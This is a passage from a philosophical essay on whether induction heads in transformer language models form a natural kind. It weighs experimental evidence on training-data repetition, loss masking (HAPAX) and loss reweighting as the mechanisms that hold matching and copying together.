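- The mismatch problem is that causes and clusters don't always pair up. HIV infection can have several origins and a single set of symptoms, while late syphilis can take different forms after the same initial infection.

Training provides a clear example of the boundary problem in weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. A programmer can add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ stands for all the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With step size η, each step of gradient descent is then

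θ_new = θ − η(∇L + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the original loss. Alternatively, the programmer can leave the loss alone and shrink every weight by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step either way. Under plain gradient descent the two procedures are identical, yet the penalty belongs to the training objective while the shrinking belongs to the dynamics. If weight decay turned out to matter for induction heads, which candidate got the credit would depend on how someone had written the program.

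Training also raises the abstraction problem. All ordinary training runs use gradient descent, but with different variants and step sizes, so a researcher could count one mechanism or several. Craver also warned of a regress. If members of a kind share a kind of mechanism, someone has to say what makes two mechanisms the same kind, and appealing to a further mechanism only raises the same question again. This is less of a problem for training than for most of biology, because two runs that apply the same equation use the same procedure in a precise sense. But that doesn't settle whether runs with slightly different equations share a mechanism.

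Onishi and Serpico accept that purposes affect classification, but deny that this makes it arbitrary. Once people choose a purpose, the world determines which classification serves it. A doctor who wants to prevent a disease needs to know how patients come to have it, but to relieve symptoms she may need to know only the process that directly produces them. Likewise, someone who wants to edit a finished network needs to know the circuit, but someone with a question about recurrence, such as whether a new network will develop induction heads, needs to know the causes at work in training.

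Muhammad Ali Khalidi hoped to avoid strict mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico describe his 2018 account as treating a natural kind as a highly connected node in a network of causes. For example, gold's atomic number, together with any of the mass numbers at which gold is stable, gives rise to its atomic radius, its ionisation energies and, in large samples under suitable conditions, its colour. This looser idea suits the four candidates, since text statistics and a training objective are not mechanisms in the strict sense.

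Onishi and Serpico reply that the problems Craver raised return when anyone draws the causal network. Suppose property Q₁ produces P whenever Q₂ or Q₃ is also present. A diagram can show this as one node, Q₁ & (Q₂ or Q₃), or as two, Q₁ & Q₂ and Q₁ & Q₃. Both diagrams describe the same facts, but the first suggests one kind and the second suggests two. Induction heads could be an example, because their behaviour can depend on records of the previous token or on records of position.

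Khalidi could answer that the diagrams agree about what would happen to P if someone removed Q₂ or Q₃. That agreement doesn't settle how many kinds there are, so the criticism stands. But an experimenter can discover which changes in training separate the properties of induction heads without counting nodes, and this is enough to compare the candidates.

### Four tests for a candidate

If a candidate mechanism holds the cluster together, **removing** the mechanism should dissolve the cluster. Researchers can't train a network with no data or no architecture, so in practice they replace one version with another. They then have to distinguish a cluster that dissolves from one that never forms. The table gives invented results for a network with 200 heads.

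| Training condition | Heads that match | Matching heads that copy | Other heads that copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 18 (90%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Candidate X changed | 0 | none to count | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Candidate Y changed | 20 | 2 (10%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |

In ordinary training, heads that match usually also copy. If changing X prevents matching heads from forming, then X is necessary for them, but it may not be what ties matching to copying. If changing Y leaves matching heads that are no more likely than other heads to copy, that is direct evidence that Y ties the two together. To separate what starts the circuit from what sustains it, researchers should change the candidate mechanism at the beginning of some runs and only after induction heads have formed in others. If the change has no effect, the candidate may still play a part, since another cause could be producing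 the same result.

A good candidate for a homeostatic mechanism is specific enough to explain why certain properties occur together instead of others. Cutting the power to a training run would prevent induction heads from forming, but it would also prevent everything else, so electricity can't explain why heads that match also copy. Changes of degree are especially useful evidence. If longer gaps between repeated phrases in the training text led to heads that match over longer gaps, the text would be shaping that property as well as allowing it to appear.

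**Stability.** A cause is stable to the degree that it keeps producing its effect when background conditions change, an idea the philosopher James Woodward discussed in 2010 in connection with causation in biology. We can use Slater's requirement of relevance to help decide which conditions to vary. Researchers regularly change random seeds, model sizes, languages and update rules, so a candidate mechanism should keep its effect across those changes if it is to support predictions about new models. A cause that works for every seed but only in small models can still support inferences about small models.

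**Independence.** Researchers also have to vary each candidate while holding the other three fixed, and a single step of training shows why this is difficult:

θ_new = θ − η ∇[average of loss(f(x; θ), y)]

The average is over a batch of examples, where x is a passage and y is the token that follows it. The examples come from the data, the loss is the objective, the function f is the architecture, and the rule for taking the step is part of the dynamics. A programmer can change any one of these in the code without changing the others. But the size and direction of the step depend on all of them, so a new dataset also changes the path gradient descent takes.

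Experiments that vary two candidate mechanisms at once can show how much the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose that induction heads form in 90% of runs with the usual data and architecture, and in none when either is different. Changing the data then lowers the rate by 90 percentage points with the usual architecture and has no effect with the other one. The effect couldn't be divided between the data and the architecture, so the homeostatic mechanism would be their combination.

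## Do the statistics of the training data hold the cluster together?

Text is full of repeated names and phrases, and a network that copies them makes better predictions. If this repetition holds the cluster together, removing it from the training data should stop the cluster from appearing, even if nothing else about training changes.

### Early experiments with images and labels

An influential early test used pictures instead of text. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels (in-weights learning)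 or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label (in-context learning).

In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the character in the ninth image also appeared three times among the eight pairs. Another character appeared three times as well, so choosing the most common label would not work. For the remaining sequences, the researchers drew characters at random from about 1,600, so there was rarely a label to copy. To measure in-context learning, they gave the network two characters that were absent from training and assigned the labels 0 and 1 to them afresh in each sequence. Memorised labels could not help, and guessing between 0 and 1 would be right half the time.

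As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, the network did better on this test and worse at recalling memorised labels. Burstiness was not enough without a large number of rare characters. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and improved further when rotating and flipping the images raised it to 12,800. Having more characters makes each one rarer and harder to memorise. Giving each character several possible labels, or using more varied images of it, also pushed the network towards in-context learning.

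In all these experiments every character was equally common, and no network stayed good at both kinds of learning. Word frequencies in a language, by contrast, roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the nth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/nᵃ, where a is close to 1. When Chan and colleagues gave their characters this distribution with a = 1, the network memorised the labels of the ten most common characters and still used the sequence to label new ones. Steeper distributions weakened in-context learning.

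Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-Context Classification Task*, followed this up by treating burstiness as a matter of degree, and found that skewed frequencies matter too. Both studies used classification tasks, in which items are neatly paired with their labels. Chan and colleagues measured what the network could do but did not look for induction heads. Their results show that the data can make a transformer more likely to copy, but not that ordinary text has this effect, or that it does so by producing induction heads.

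### Removing repetition from natural text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested the hypothesis directly on language models in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Their main model was a small two-layer version of GPT-2 with eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters. They trained it on a billion tokens of English web text from the CC-100 collection.

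They began by varying the context size, the number of tokens the model can use at once. With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no induction heads formed. At 32 tokens they were very weak at best, and they became stronger as the context grew. In short contexts, a head can get a high prefix-matching score by chance, because a head with only four positions gives each of them 25% of its attention on average. The researchers therefore simulated heads with random attention and required a score that fewer than 1% of them would reach. This threshold was 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens and 0.16 for a context of 16.

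Short passages contain little to copy. More than 95% of the 16-token passages had no repeated pair of tokens. But with shorter passages, the model also trains on fewer tokens per weight update, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of repetition.

Aoyama and colleagues therefore held the context size and the number of passages per update fixed, and varied the share of training passages that contained at least one naturally repeated pair. When the share was 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, a larger share made the prefix-matching score climb faster and finish higher, but had no significant effect on when the score began to climb.

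This comes close to changing only the data, since the text is still natural and the objective, architecture and update rule are the same. But passages without repetition probably differ from other passages in further ways. Lists, tables and computer code contain more repetition than ordinary prose, so choosing passages by repetition also changes the mix of genres.

### Frequency and reliability

Text can be repetitive in ways that don't help a network copy. "The" recurs constantly, but a different word usually follows it each time. Aoyama and colleagues separate two quantities:

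- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage.
- Reliability is the share of those recurrences in which the token that follows has followed it before.

They illustrate this with the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F". The last four of its ten tokens appeared earlier, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, only A and E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

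The researchers generated artificial text so that they could vary frequency and reliability separately. They recorded how often each token follows each other token in CC-100, sampled new 64-token passages from those statistics, and forced the second half of each passage to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. Lowering either quantity far enough prevented induction heads from forming.

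Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though 9% of tokens started a repeated pair in both cases.

A simple calculation suggests why. Take the earlier example of an induction head that raises the probability of B from 1% to about 17%. If B comes next, the loss on that token falls by 2.83. If something else comes next, the loss rises by 0.17, because every other token has become less likely. The head therefore lowers the average loss only if B follows at least 6% of the time. Suppose the head has a chance to copy at 10% of tokens (its frequency), and B follows in 90% of those cases (its reliability). The average benefit is then about 0.25 per token of text. If the two numbers are swapped, the benefit falls to 0.11, because the head copies more often but is usually wrong.

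Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to the 60 results. Writing f for frequency and r for reliability, the predicted prefix-matching score of the best head is

score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln f + 1.251 ln r + 2.322))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score is one half when the expression in the inner brackets is zero, which happens when

r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378)

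At a frequency of 0.1, the factor f^(−0.378) is about 2.39, so a score of one half requires a reliability of about 0.37. At a frequency of 0.01, the factor is about 5.70 and the required reliability rises to about 0.89.

The formula fits the artificial text well but not natural text. Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four large collections of training text. The table gives their averages for 64-token passages, tokenized with GPT-2's vocabulary, next to the reliability the formula would require.

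| Collection | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability needed for a score of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Only the Pile, which EleutherAI used to train the Pythia models, is above the boundary. The formula predicts a score of almost zero for CC-100, yet induction heads form in models trained on CC-100 with a context of 64 tokens. The comparison is rough because the researchers controlled only the second half of each artificial passage, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

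A more plausible explanation is that repetition in natural text is concentrated after certain tokens, which an average doesn't show. The artificial text had the same repetition rate for every token. In natural text, a rare surname may follow a first name every time, while "the" almost never leads to a repeated pair. A head that copies mainly after names could then be useful even if average reliability is low. Reliability also varies widely between CC-100 passages, with a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Aoyama and colleagues call it an open question whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of language. Their experiment is good evidence that frequency and reliability matter, but the exact boundary seems to be specific to the text they generated.

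### Repetition without local dependency

In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues dropped the statistics of English altogether and built nine artificial languages with 10,000 tokens. The languages differed in three properties:

- In languages with local dependency, the current token affects which token is likely to come next, as "Barack" makes "Obama" likely.
- In languages with categories, tokens fall into groups with similar continuations, much as nouns do.
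- The overall frequencies of tokens were equal, bell-shaped or Zipfian.

The researchers then imposed different amounts of repetition on text from each language.

No language produced induction heads when there was very little repetition (a frequency and reliability of 0.1), but every language with local dependency did when there was a great deal (0.9 for both). Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the language with local dependency, categories and Zipfian frequencies produced them. Natural languages have all three. The properties that Chan and colleagues identified may therefore matter most when repetition is scarce.

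As measured by the prefix-matching score, induction heads failed to form in languages without local dependency, even at the highest level of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues repeated the analysis with a copying measure called logit attribution, which is how much a head's output raises the logit of the correct token compared with the other tokens in the sequence. They also tested how well the whole network recalled the right token. By these measures, something like induction heads did form in some of the highly repetitive languages without local dependency.

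The researchers can't explain the discrepancy. They point out that forcing the training text to repeat created some dependency between its tokens, even when the underlying language had none. They also suggest that heads with low prefix-matching scores and high logit attribution might use a different mechanism. If so, this change to the data produced heads that copy the right token without the usual attention pattern, separating two properties that normally occur together. That would be important evidence about what keeps them together, but researchers would first have to look inside these heads.

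### When induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues also found a rule for the timing of induction heads. Let B be the batch size, which is the number of passages that the model processes at each update, and let C be the context size. The number of updates before the prefix-matching score begins to rise is roughly

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the top of this fraction is about 574,000 and the bottom is about 205, so the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 46 million. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23% but doubles the tokens per update, so the total number of tokens rises by about 55%.

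The researchers fitted the rule to 35 models, then trained six of the configurations again with two more random seeds each. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the three runs averaged about 3,200 updates, somewhat more than the rule predicts. Across the six configurations, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from about 2% to 16%, so the timing depends little on the seed.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the rule's accuracy because both numbers include the batch size and the context size as factors. A stricter test is to fit the rule to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In five such tests, the rule explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

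Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. But the rule may fail for smaller models. The Pythia models use a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the rule predicts that induction heads start to form after about 390 updates. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model with these settings and found that its strongest induction head started to form only after about 1,000 updates.

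The timing rule does not seem to support the data hypothesis, even though longer passages contain more repetition. In the experiment with selected passages, more repetition made the heads grow faster and stronger but did not make them start forming earlier. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the start depends mainly on how many tokens the model sees at each update, which is a feature of the training procedure. Repetition therefore seems to explain whether induction heads form and how strong they become better than it explains when they begin to form.

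Longer contexts can also delay learning. In *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found this in a recall task, where the network has to retrieve an item from earlier in the sequence. Repetition in the training data also affected learning in this task. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right item harder to find among the distractors, but that in ordinary text the extra tokens and repetition usually outweigh this difficulty.

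### Tracing heads to particular texts

The experiments so far changed the data in bulk. Chen and colleagues instead asked which individual passages in ordinary training data contribute most to an induction head. They estimated each passage's contribution with an influence function:

I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the loss on passage z, and f measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it should copy. The vector −∇L(z) is the direction in which gradient descent would move the weights to predict the passage better. The matrix H describes how the loss curves, and its inverse corrects for some directions being easier to move in than others. If moving in the corrected direction also raises f, then I(z) is positive and the passage helps the head form. The researchers applied the formula only to the head's own weights, and had to approximate H because it is so large.

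The most influential passages were extremely repetitive. Many contained XML, LaTeX, computer code or database records, and some were meaningless strings of a few repeated characters. Passages that helped one induction head usually helped the others too, but they had much less influence on other kinds of heads.

To check these estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. In some runs they blocked weight updates from the most influential passages, generally about 10% of those they had scored. This delayed or weakened the strongest induction head, whereas blocking updates from the same number of random passages had almost no effect. In other runs they inserted extra copies of the influential passages, and the head formed sooner. The same interventions worked for previous-token heads, with passages chosen for their influence on those heads.

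Particular passages affect how fast induction heads form, but ordinary text seems to contain so much repetition that no small set of passages is essential. Chen and colleagues' models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed the influential passages or repeated them. In another run, they blocked a random 95% of passages during part of the period when the head was forming, and its score still rose. These results suggest a weaker claim than the one Chen and colleagues make, which is that the influential passages are necessary for the circuit to develop.

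It is also unclear whether the amount of repetition alone makes a passage influential. As a control, Chen and colleagues added passages that matched the influential ones in subject area, unpredictability, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. These had a weaker effect than the influential passages. Perhaps the length of the repeated stretches or the distance between them matters, but the experiment doesn't show which features explain the difference.

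The effect of a passage also depends on when the network receives it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show this first in a toy network that learns to tell animals from plants and later mammals from birds. Training on "dog" at first helps the network with "sparrow", because both are animals, but later it hurts, because only one is a mammal. Removing an example had the largest effect at the stage when its estimated influence peaked.

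Lee and colleagues then examined tokens that complete a pattern from earlier in the text. In Pythia models, the influence of these tokens on one another began to grow after about 128 updates, peaked around 30,000 and then declined. In a small language model they trained, giving such patterns extra weight sped up the development of induction heads much more if done when the circuit was starting to form than if done earlier.

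Chen and colleagues found that influential passages from early, middle and late parts of the training data all worked about equally well, but they inserted all those passages at the same point in training. Their finding is compatible with the previous result if helpful passages occur throughout the data and have most effect once the network can use them.

### Does the compensation in the 160M model resemble homeostasis?

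In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' interventions moved the induction heads' scores mostly in the same direction, none by much more than 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker, including one whose score fell by 0.26, while others became stronger. Chen and colleagues describe this as compensation and suggest that larger models may redistribute a task among spare heads, although they leave the explanation open.

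This looks a little like homeostasis, because other heads seem to make up for the weakened one, but the same pattern could arise without any compensation. If several heads could become induction heads, a small change in the data could determine which of them do, much as a different random seed might. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could repeat the run while keeping the weakened head at its normal strength, perhaps by copying its weights from an undisturbed run. If the other heads still became stronger, they would be responding to the data and not to the first head's weakening.

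Researchers would also need to know what stays constant. The natural candidate is the network's overall ability to copy. A change in the heads that do the copying isn't evidence that this overall ability is regulated. The similar final scores after removal and repetition are more suggestive, but any learning process that levels off could produce them.

Even if the compensation is real, repetition can't be what compensates, because the training text stays the same when a head gets weaker. The weaker head changes the loss on repeated tokens, and with it the direction in which gradient descent moves the other heads' weights. Repetition would be more like the power supply of Slater's thermostat, which has to be on for the device to work but doesn't respond to the temperature.

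### Sequences that are not language

If repetition is the cause, language should not be essential. Models trained on the artificial languages support this, since they formed induction heads even though the tokens had no meaning. The experiments with handwritten characters also suggest that burstiness encourages copying outside language, but they provide no evidence about the heads involved.

DNA is a harder case. Genomes contain many repeated stretches, which an induction head could help predict. But a model that reads DNA one letter at a time has only four main tokens, so almost everything repeats by chance. In a random string of 64 letters, about 94% of the letters have appeared before. Nearly all of the 16 possible pairs soon occur as well, so the reliability, as Aoyama and colleagues count it, is close to 0.8. Their formula would predict strong induction heads, even though copying would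 be useless because every letter is equally likely to come next whatever came before.

The formula was never meant for a vocabulary of four, but the example shows that mere repetition can't be the relevant cause. An earlier "A B" has to make B more likely after the next A than it would otherwise be. Researchers could test this by training some models on real DNA sequences and others on shuffled ones that keep the same letter frequencies but lose the long repeats. If induction heads formed only with the real sequences, that would be evidence that they depend on predictive repetition in general and not on anything peculiar to language.

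### How repetition fares on the four tests

The best support for the data hypothesis is that reducing repetition prevented induction heads from forming in both natural and artificial text. But the experiments did not remove repetition after the heads had formed, so they did not test whether the heads need it to persist. There is also some reason to doubt that the right data are enough to sustain them. Chan and colleagues found that networks sometimes became good at in-context learning and then drifted towards memorisation, even though the share of bursty sequences stayed the same.

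The evidence on specificity is mixed. Repetition explains why a head that both matches and copies is useful, since neither property lowers the loss on repeated text without the other. In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues measured the main induction head's attention pattern and how far the correct token's logit fell when they disabled the head. The two measures rose and fell together under every change to the data. The networks' in-context learning scores were also higher when the heads were stronger, though repetitive text might improve these scores through other components as well.

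In Aoyama and colleagues' grid, however, the most repetitive text produced very strong prefix matching but only moderate copying, weaker than with some less repetitive text. Together with the unexplained heads in languages without local dependency, this suggests that the link between matching and copying can weaken when the data are unusual enough. Ordinary text may keep the two properties together only within a certain range.

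**Stability** is good within ordinary language modelling. The effect of repetition has appeared in models of several sizes, and models trained on either CC-100 or the Pile develop induction heads, although reliability differs by a factor of five between the two datasets. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract repetitive patterns from the passages that most influenced their smallest network, and generated new training text from those patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10–16% in all four sizes of Pythia they tried. In the largest, it worked better than text based on that model's own influential passages. Repetition should therefore have its usual effect in a new transformer trained on ordinary text, though nobody can yet give a threshold that holds across datasets.

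The most serious difficulty is independence, because the statistics depend partly on how engineers process the text. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and one with a smaller vocabulary breaks more words into pieces that then recur together. In 64-token passages from CC-100, reliability is about 0.09 with the tokenizer of Google's T5 model, which has some 32,000 tokens, and 0.06 with that of Meta's Llama 3, which has 128,000.

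The effect of the data also depends on the type of network. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary, on the same bursty sequences. These networks failed to learn in context, even with as many parameters as the transformers. Repeated text can change a network's weights only through the loss, so to separate the data's effect from the objective's, researchers have to leave the repetitions in the text but exclude them from the loss.

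## Does the training objective hold the cluster together?

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether induction heads still form when researchers leave every repetition in the training text without rewarding the network for predicting it. They used language models with a billion parameters.

### How the loss ties matching to copying

Suppose "A B" has appeared earlier in a passage, the current token is A, and the network gives B a probability p. Raising B's logit lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p if B comes next, and increases it at a rate of p if another token does. When p is 1%, a single position where B comes next pushes its logit up as strongly as 99 positions where another token comes next push it down.

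A head's effect on that logit is roughly a × w. Here a is the share of its attention on the earlier B, and w is how much it raises B's logit per unit of attention. When B does come next, small increases in a and w reduce the loss at these rates:

benefit of attending more = (1 − p) × w

benefit of copying more strongly = (1 − p) × a

Matching and copying are each useful only to the extent that the head already does the other. The benefit of stronger copying is about 0.02 if the head gives the earlier B 2% of its attention, and about 0.89 if it gives 90%. The objective therefore favors developing both in the same head, even though they depend on separate weights.

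When B does not come next, the benefits become −p × w and −p × a. A head can then reduce the loss by attending to the earlier B and lowering its logit with a negative w. So the same objective could link matching to suppression if the loss counted different positions.

### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Şahin and colleagues call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Write xⱼ for the token at position j. HAPAX leaves position j out of the loss if there is an earlier position i where

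xᵢ₋₁ = xⱼ₋₁ and xᵢ = xⱼ

In "A B C A B C", the last two tokens don't count, because "A B" and "B C" have both appeared before. The second A still counts, because "C A" is new and an induction head could not have predicted it. All six tokens remain in the input, so the network can still attend to them.

Şahin and colleagues trained one model with the ordinary loss and another with HAPAX. Both used the Pythia settings, the same random seed and the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. HAPAX left 31.7% of those tokens out of the loss. Since training on fewer tokens might weaken any ability, they also trained a third model, leaving the same number of positions in each passage out of the loss but choosing them at random.

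To test copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. The table shows the accuracy after 5,000 training steps and how many heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at any point in the full 19,900 steps.

| Loss | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Heads that exceeded 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 12 of 128 |
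| Random positions left out | 93.5% | not reported |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 1 of 128 |

The random control leaves about two thirds of the copyable positions in the loss, mixed with other positions in the usual proportion, so copying remains as useful as before. The HAPAX model was not simply undertrained, since its loss was lower than the ordinary model's at positions that copying can't predict.

Some copying developed under HAPAX. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. Near-duplicate tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it, may be one source of this copying, since the rule treats them as different. A stricter version that also left out pairs of tokens with similar input vectors excluded 52.5% of tokens and widened the final gap to 89%.

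The main comparison used one seed. With two more seeds, the ordinary loss produced 8 and 9 heads above 0.8, and HAPAX produced 1 and 2, though these runs used different hardware and numerical precision. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed a similar drop in copying. The random control ran only once, for 5,000 steps, and all of these models are much smaller than the largest language models.

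HAPAX also tests Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction heads are a stage in the development of function-vector heads, which carry information about the task in a prompt. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and few-shot learning still depended on them. On 34 tasks that require more than copying from the prompt, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the worked examples never contained the correct answer, the HAPAX model did better, scoring 22.1% against the ordinary model's 15.1%. Function-vector heads therefore do not need a large group of strong induction heads to form, but they may still need one, since one strong induction head remained in the HAPAX model.

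### Heads that match but suppress

The heads that still matched prefixes provide the more important result for a property cluster. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model, replaced each head's output at the final position with its average output on ordinary text, and measured the change in the probability of the correct repeated token. Six of the ten heads in the HAPAX model had been lowering that probability, compared with two in the ordinary model.

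This is what the masking rule should encourage. Whenever A recurs at a position that still counts toward the loss, the correct next token is one that has not followed A before in that passage, so the network can lower its loss by making the tokens that did follow A less likely. HAPAX therefore penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. The model's accuracy at continuing repeated natural text rose early in training, as it learned the language, and then declined.

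Suppression usually lowers the loss only slightly. Eliminating a token with a probability of 1% lowers it by 0.01, whereas copying lowered it by 2.83 in the earlier example. This may be why HAPAX produced so few strong matching heads.

Suppressing heads also occur in models trained with the ordinary loss. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how they improve calibration by preventing naive copying. For example, such a head can stop the model from completing "All's fair in love and" with "love". Copying without matching is also common, since Olsson and colleagues regard induction heads as a subset of a larger group of copying heads. HAPAX makes it less reliable to infer copying from matching, which is the inference at issue here.

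The evidence for this separation is thin. It comes from ten heads in each of two models, and the researchers don't report the same count for the extra seeds. If the heads were independent and suppression were equally common in both models, a gap this large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Most of the ten HAPAX heads also had match scores below 0.8, so some might not count as induction heads under a strict cutoff.

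### Copying without the usual attention pattern

Before choosing HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss, proportional to the average prefix-matching score of all the heads. When they measured that score on synthetic sequences, the network learned to avoid the pattern only on those sequences and still matched and copied in natural text.

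When the score was measured on the training text, matching fell on both kinds of sequence, but the network could still copy random tokens. Its heads attended one position later than usual. In "A B C A", such a head attends to C instead of B, but it can still retrieve B if a previous-token head has stored at C's position that B came just before. Copying therefore continued without the usual prefix matching, which is the reverse of the separation in HAPAX.

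The researchers also damaged the heads while training a 160-million-parameter model, resetting a head's weights to random values whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. The network then produced about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as it did without the resets. When they also reset the optimizer's stored information about past updates to those heads, training stalled and the scores of all the heads rose.

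This is closer to homeostasis than the compensation that Chen and colleagues reported, because here the researchers deliberately damaged the heads and matching returned. But they counted heads by their attention and did not report whether each new head also copied, so the experiment does not establish that the whole cluster returns.

### Why some matching remains

Previous-token heads can be useful for reasons unrelated to induction, such as joining the fragments of a word. If they form for those reasons, later heads might match prefixes to some degree without being trained to. Even random query and key weights sometimes give a slightly higher score when both vectors encode the same token.

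Şahin and colleagues tested this possibility by patching, which means copying the internal vectors from one network into another.

1. They ran the ordinary model from step 5,000 on repeated random tokens and saved the output of layer 4, the earliest layer with a strong previous-token head.
2. They ran the same model with its untrained starting weights on those tokens, but replaced its layer-4 output with the saved one.
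3. They measured prefix matching in the later heads, whose weights were still random.

When the researchers patched in the earlier layer's output, the highest score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads with the highest scores after patching were also among the best matchers at the end of ordinary training. Patching also improved two of the three best matchers in the trained HAPAX model, which had the same starting weights.

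Some heads therefore seem to start with a slight tendency to match, though the test used only one set of starting weights. The score of 0.122 is far below those of trained induction heads. The starting weights may help determine which heads specialise in matching, while most of the strengthening happens during training. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) gave a network a finished first layer and trained the rest. Consistent with a role for the starting weights, learning was much faster when that layer came from a run with the same ones.

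### Turning the reward up and down

HAPAX either counts a position or ignores it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, varied how much certain tokens count. Their model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLP layers. To find the tokens that matter for the induction circuit, they estimated a quantity called susceptibility for each token and each head:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

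Here ℓ is the loss on that token, L is the average loss, and φ is how much L rises when only the head's weights change from their trained values. The covariance is over many sets of weights close to the trained ones. Susceptibility predicts how counting the token slightly more in the training loss would affect φ, and therefore how tightly the loss constrains the head.

With 16 heads, each token has 16 susceptibilities. One main pattern of variation in these numbers separated tokens that complete a repeated pair from other tokens, especially word endings. Wang and Murfet set each token's weight in the loss by its position on this scale. Tokens strongly associated with induction received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and tokens at the other end kept a weight of 1.

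They trained four models with each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and match more strongly. Models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, but those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, so the two parts of the circuit developed or failed to develop together in this small model.

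Setting the weight to 0 also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly selective. But the graded effect is still useful evidence, because a general disruption of training would not explain why the heads form sooner when these tokens get extra weight.

### Is this the objective or the data?

Wang and Murfet describe their intervention as a change to the data distribution. Şahin and colleagues do something very similar, and describe it both as removing terms from the training objective and as creating a data distribution in which induction can't predict the next token. Both descriptions are correct. Let q(c, y) be how often token y follows context c in the training text, and let w(c, y) be the weight of that prediction in the loss. Then

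Σ q(c, y) w(c, y) ℓ(c, y) = Z Σ q′(c, y) ℓ(c, y), where q′ = q × w / Z

Z is the average weight and only rescales the loss, so the weighted loss on the original data has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on data with frequencies q′.

For example, suppose A recurs after an earlier "A B" at 100 positions, and B follows at 40 of them. Changing the weight of those 40 positions has the same effect as changing how often B follows.

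| Weight where B follows | Total weight for B | Total weight for other tokens | Effective share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| 4 | 160 | 60 | 73% |

This effective share is close to what Aoyama and colleagues call reliability, which they varied by changing the text. The experiments on text and on loss weights both change how often copying gives the right answer among the predictions that count toward the loss, so they are not evidence for two separate mechanisms.

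The equivalence is limited, however, because the frequencies q′ describe a set of separate prediction problems that no ordinary collection of documents could produce. Each token in a document is a prediction target at one position and part of the context at later positions. HAPAX removes the second B as a target but leaves it in the context, whereas deleting the B from the document would also change the network's later input.

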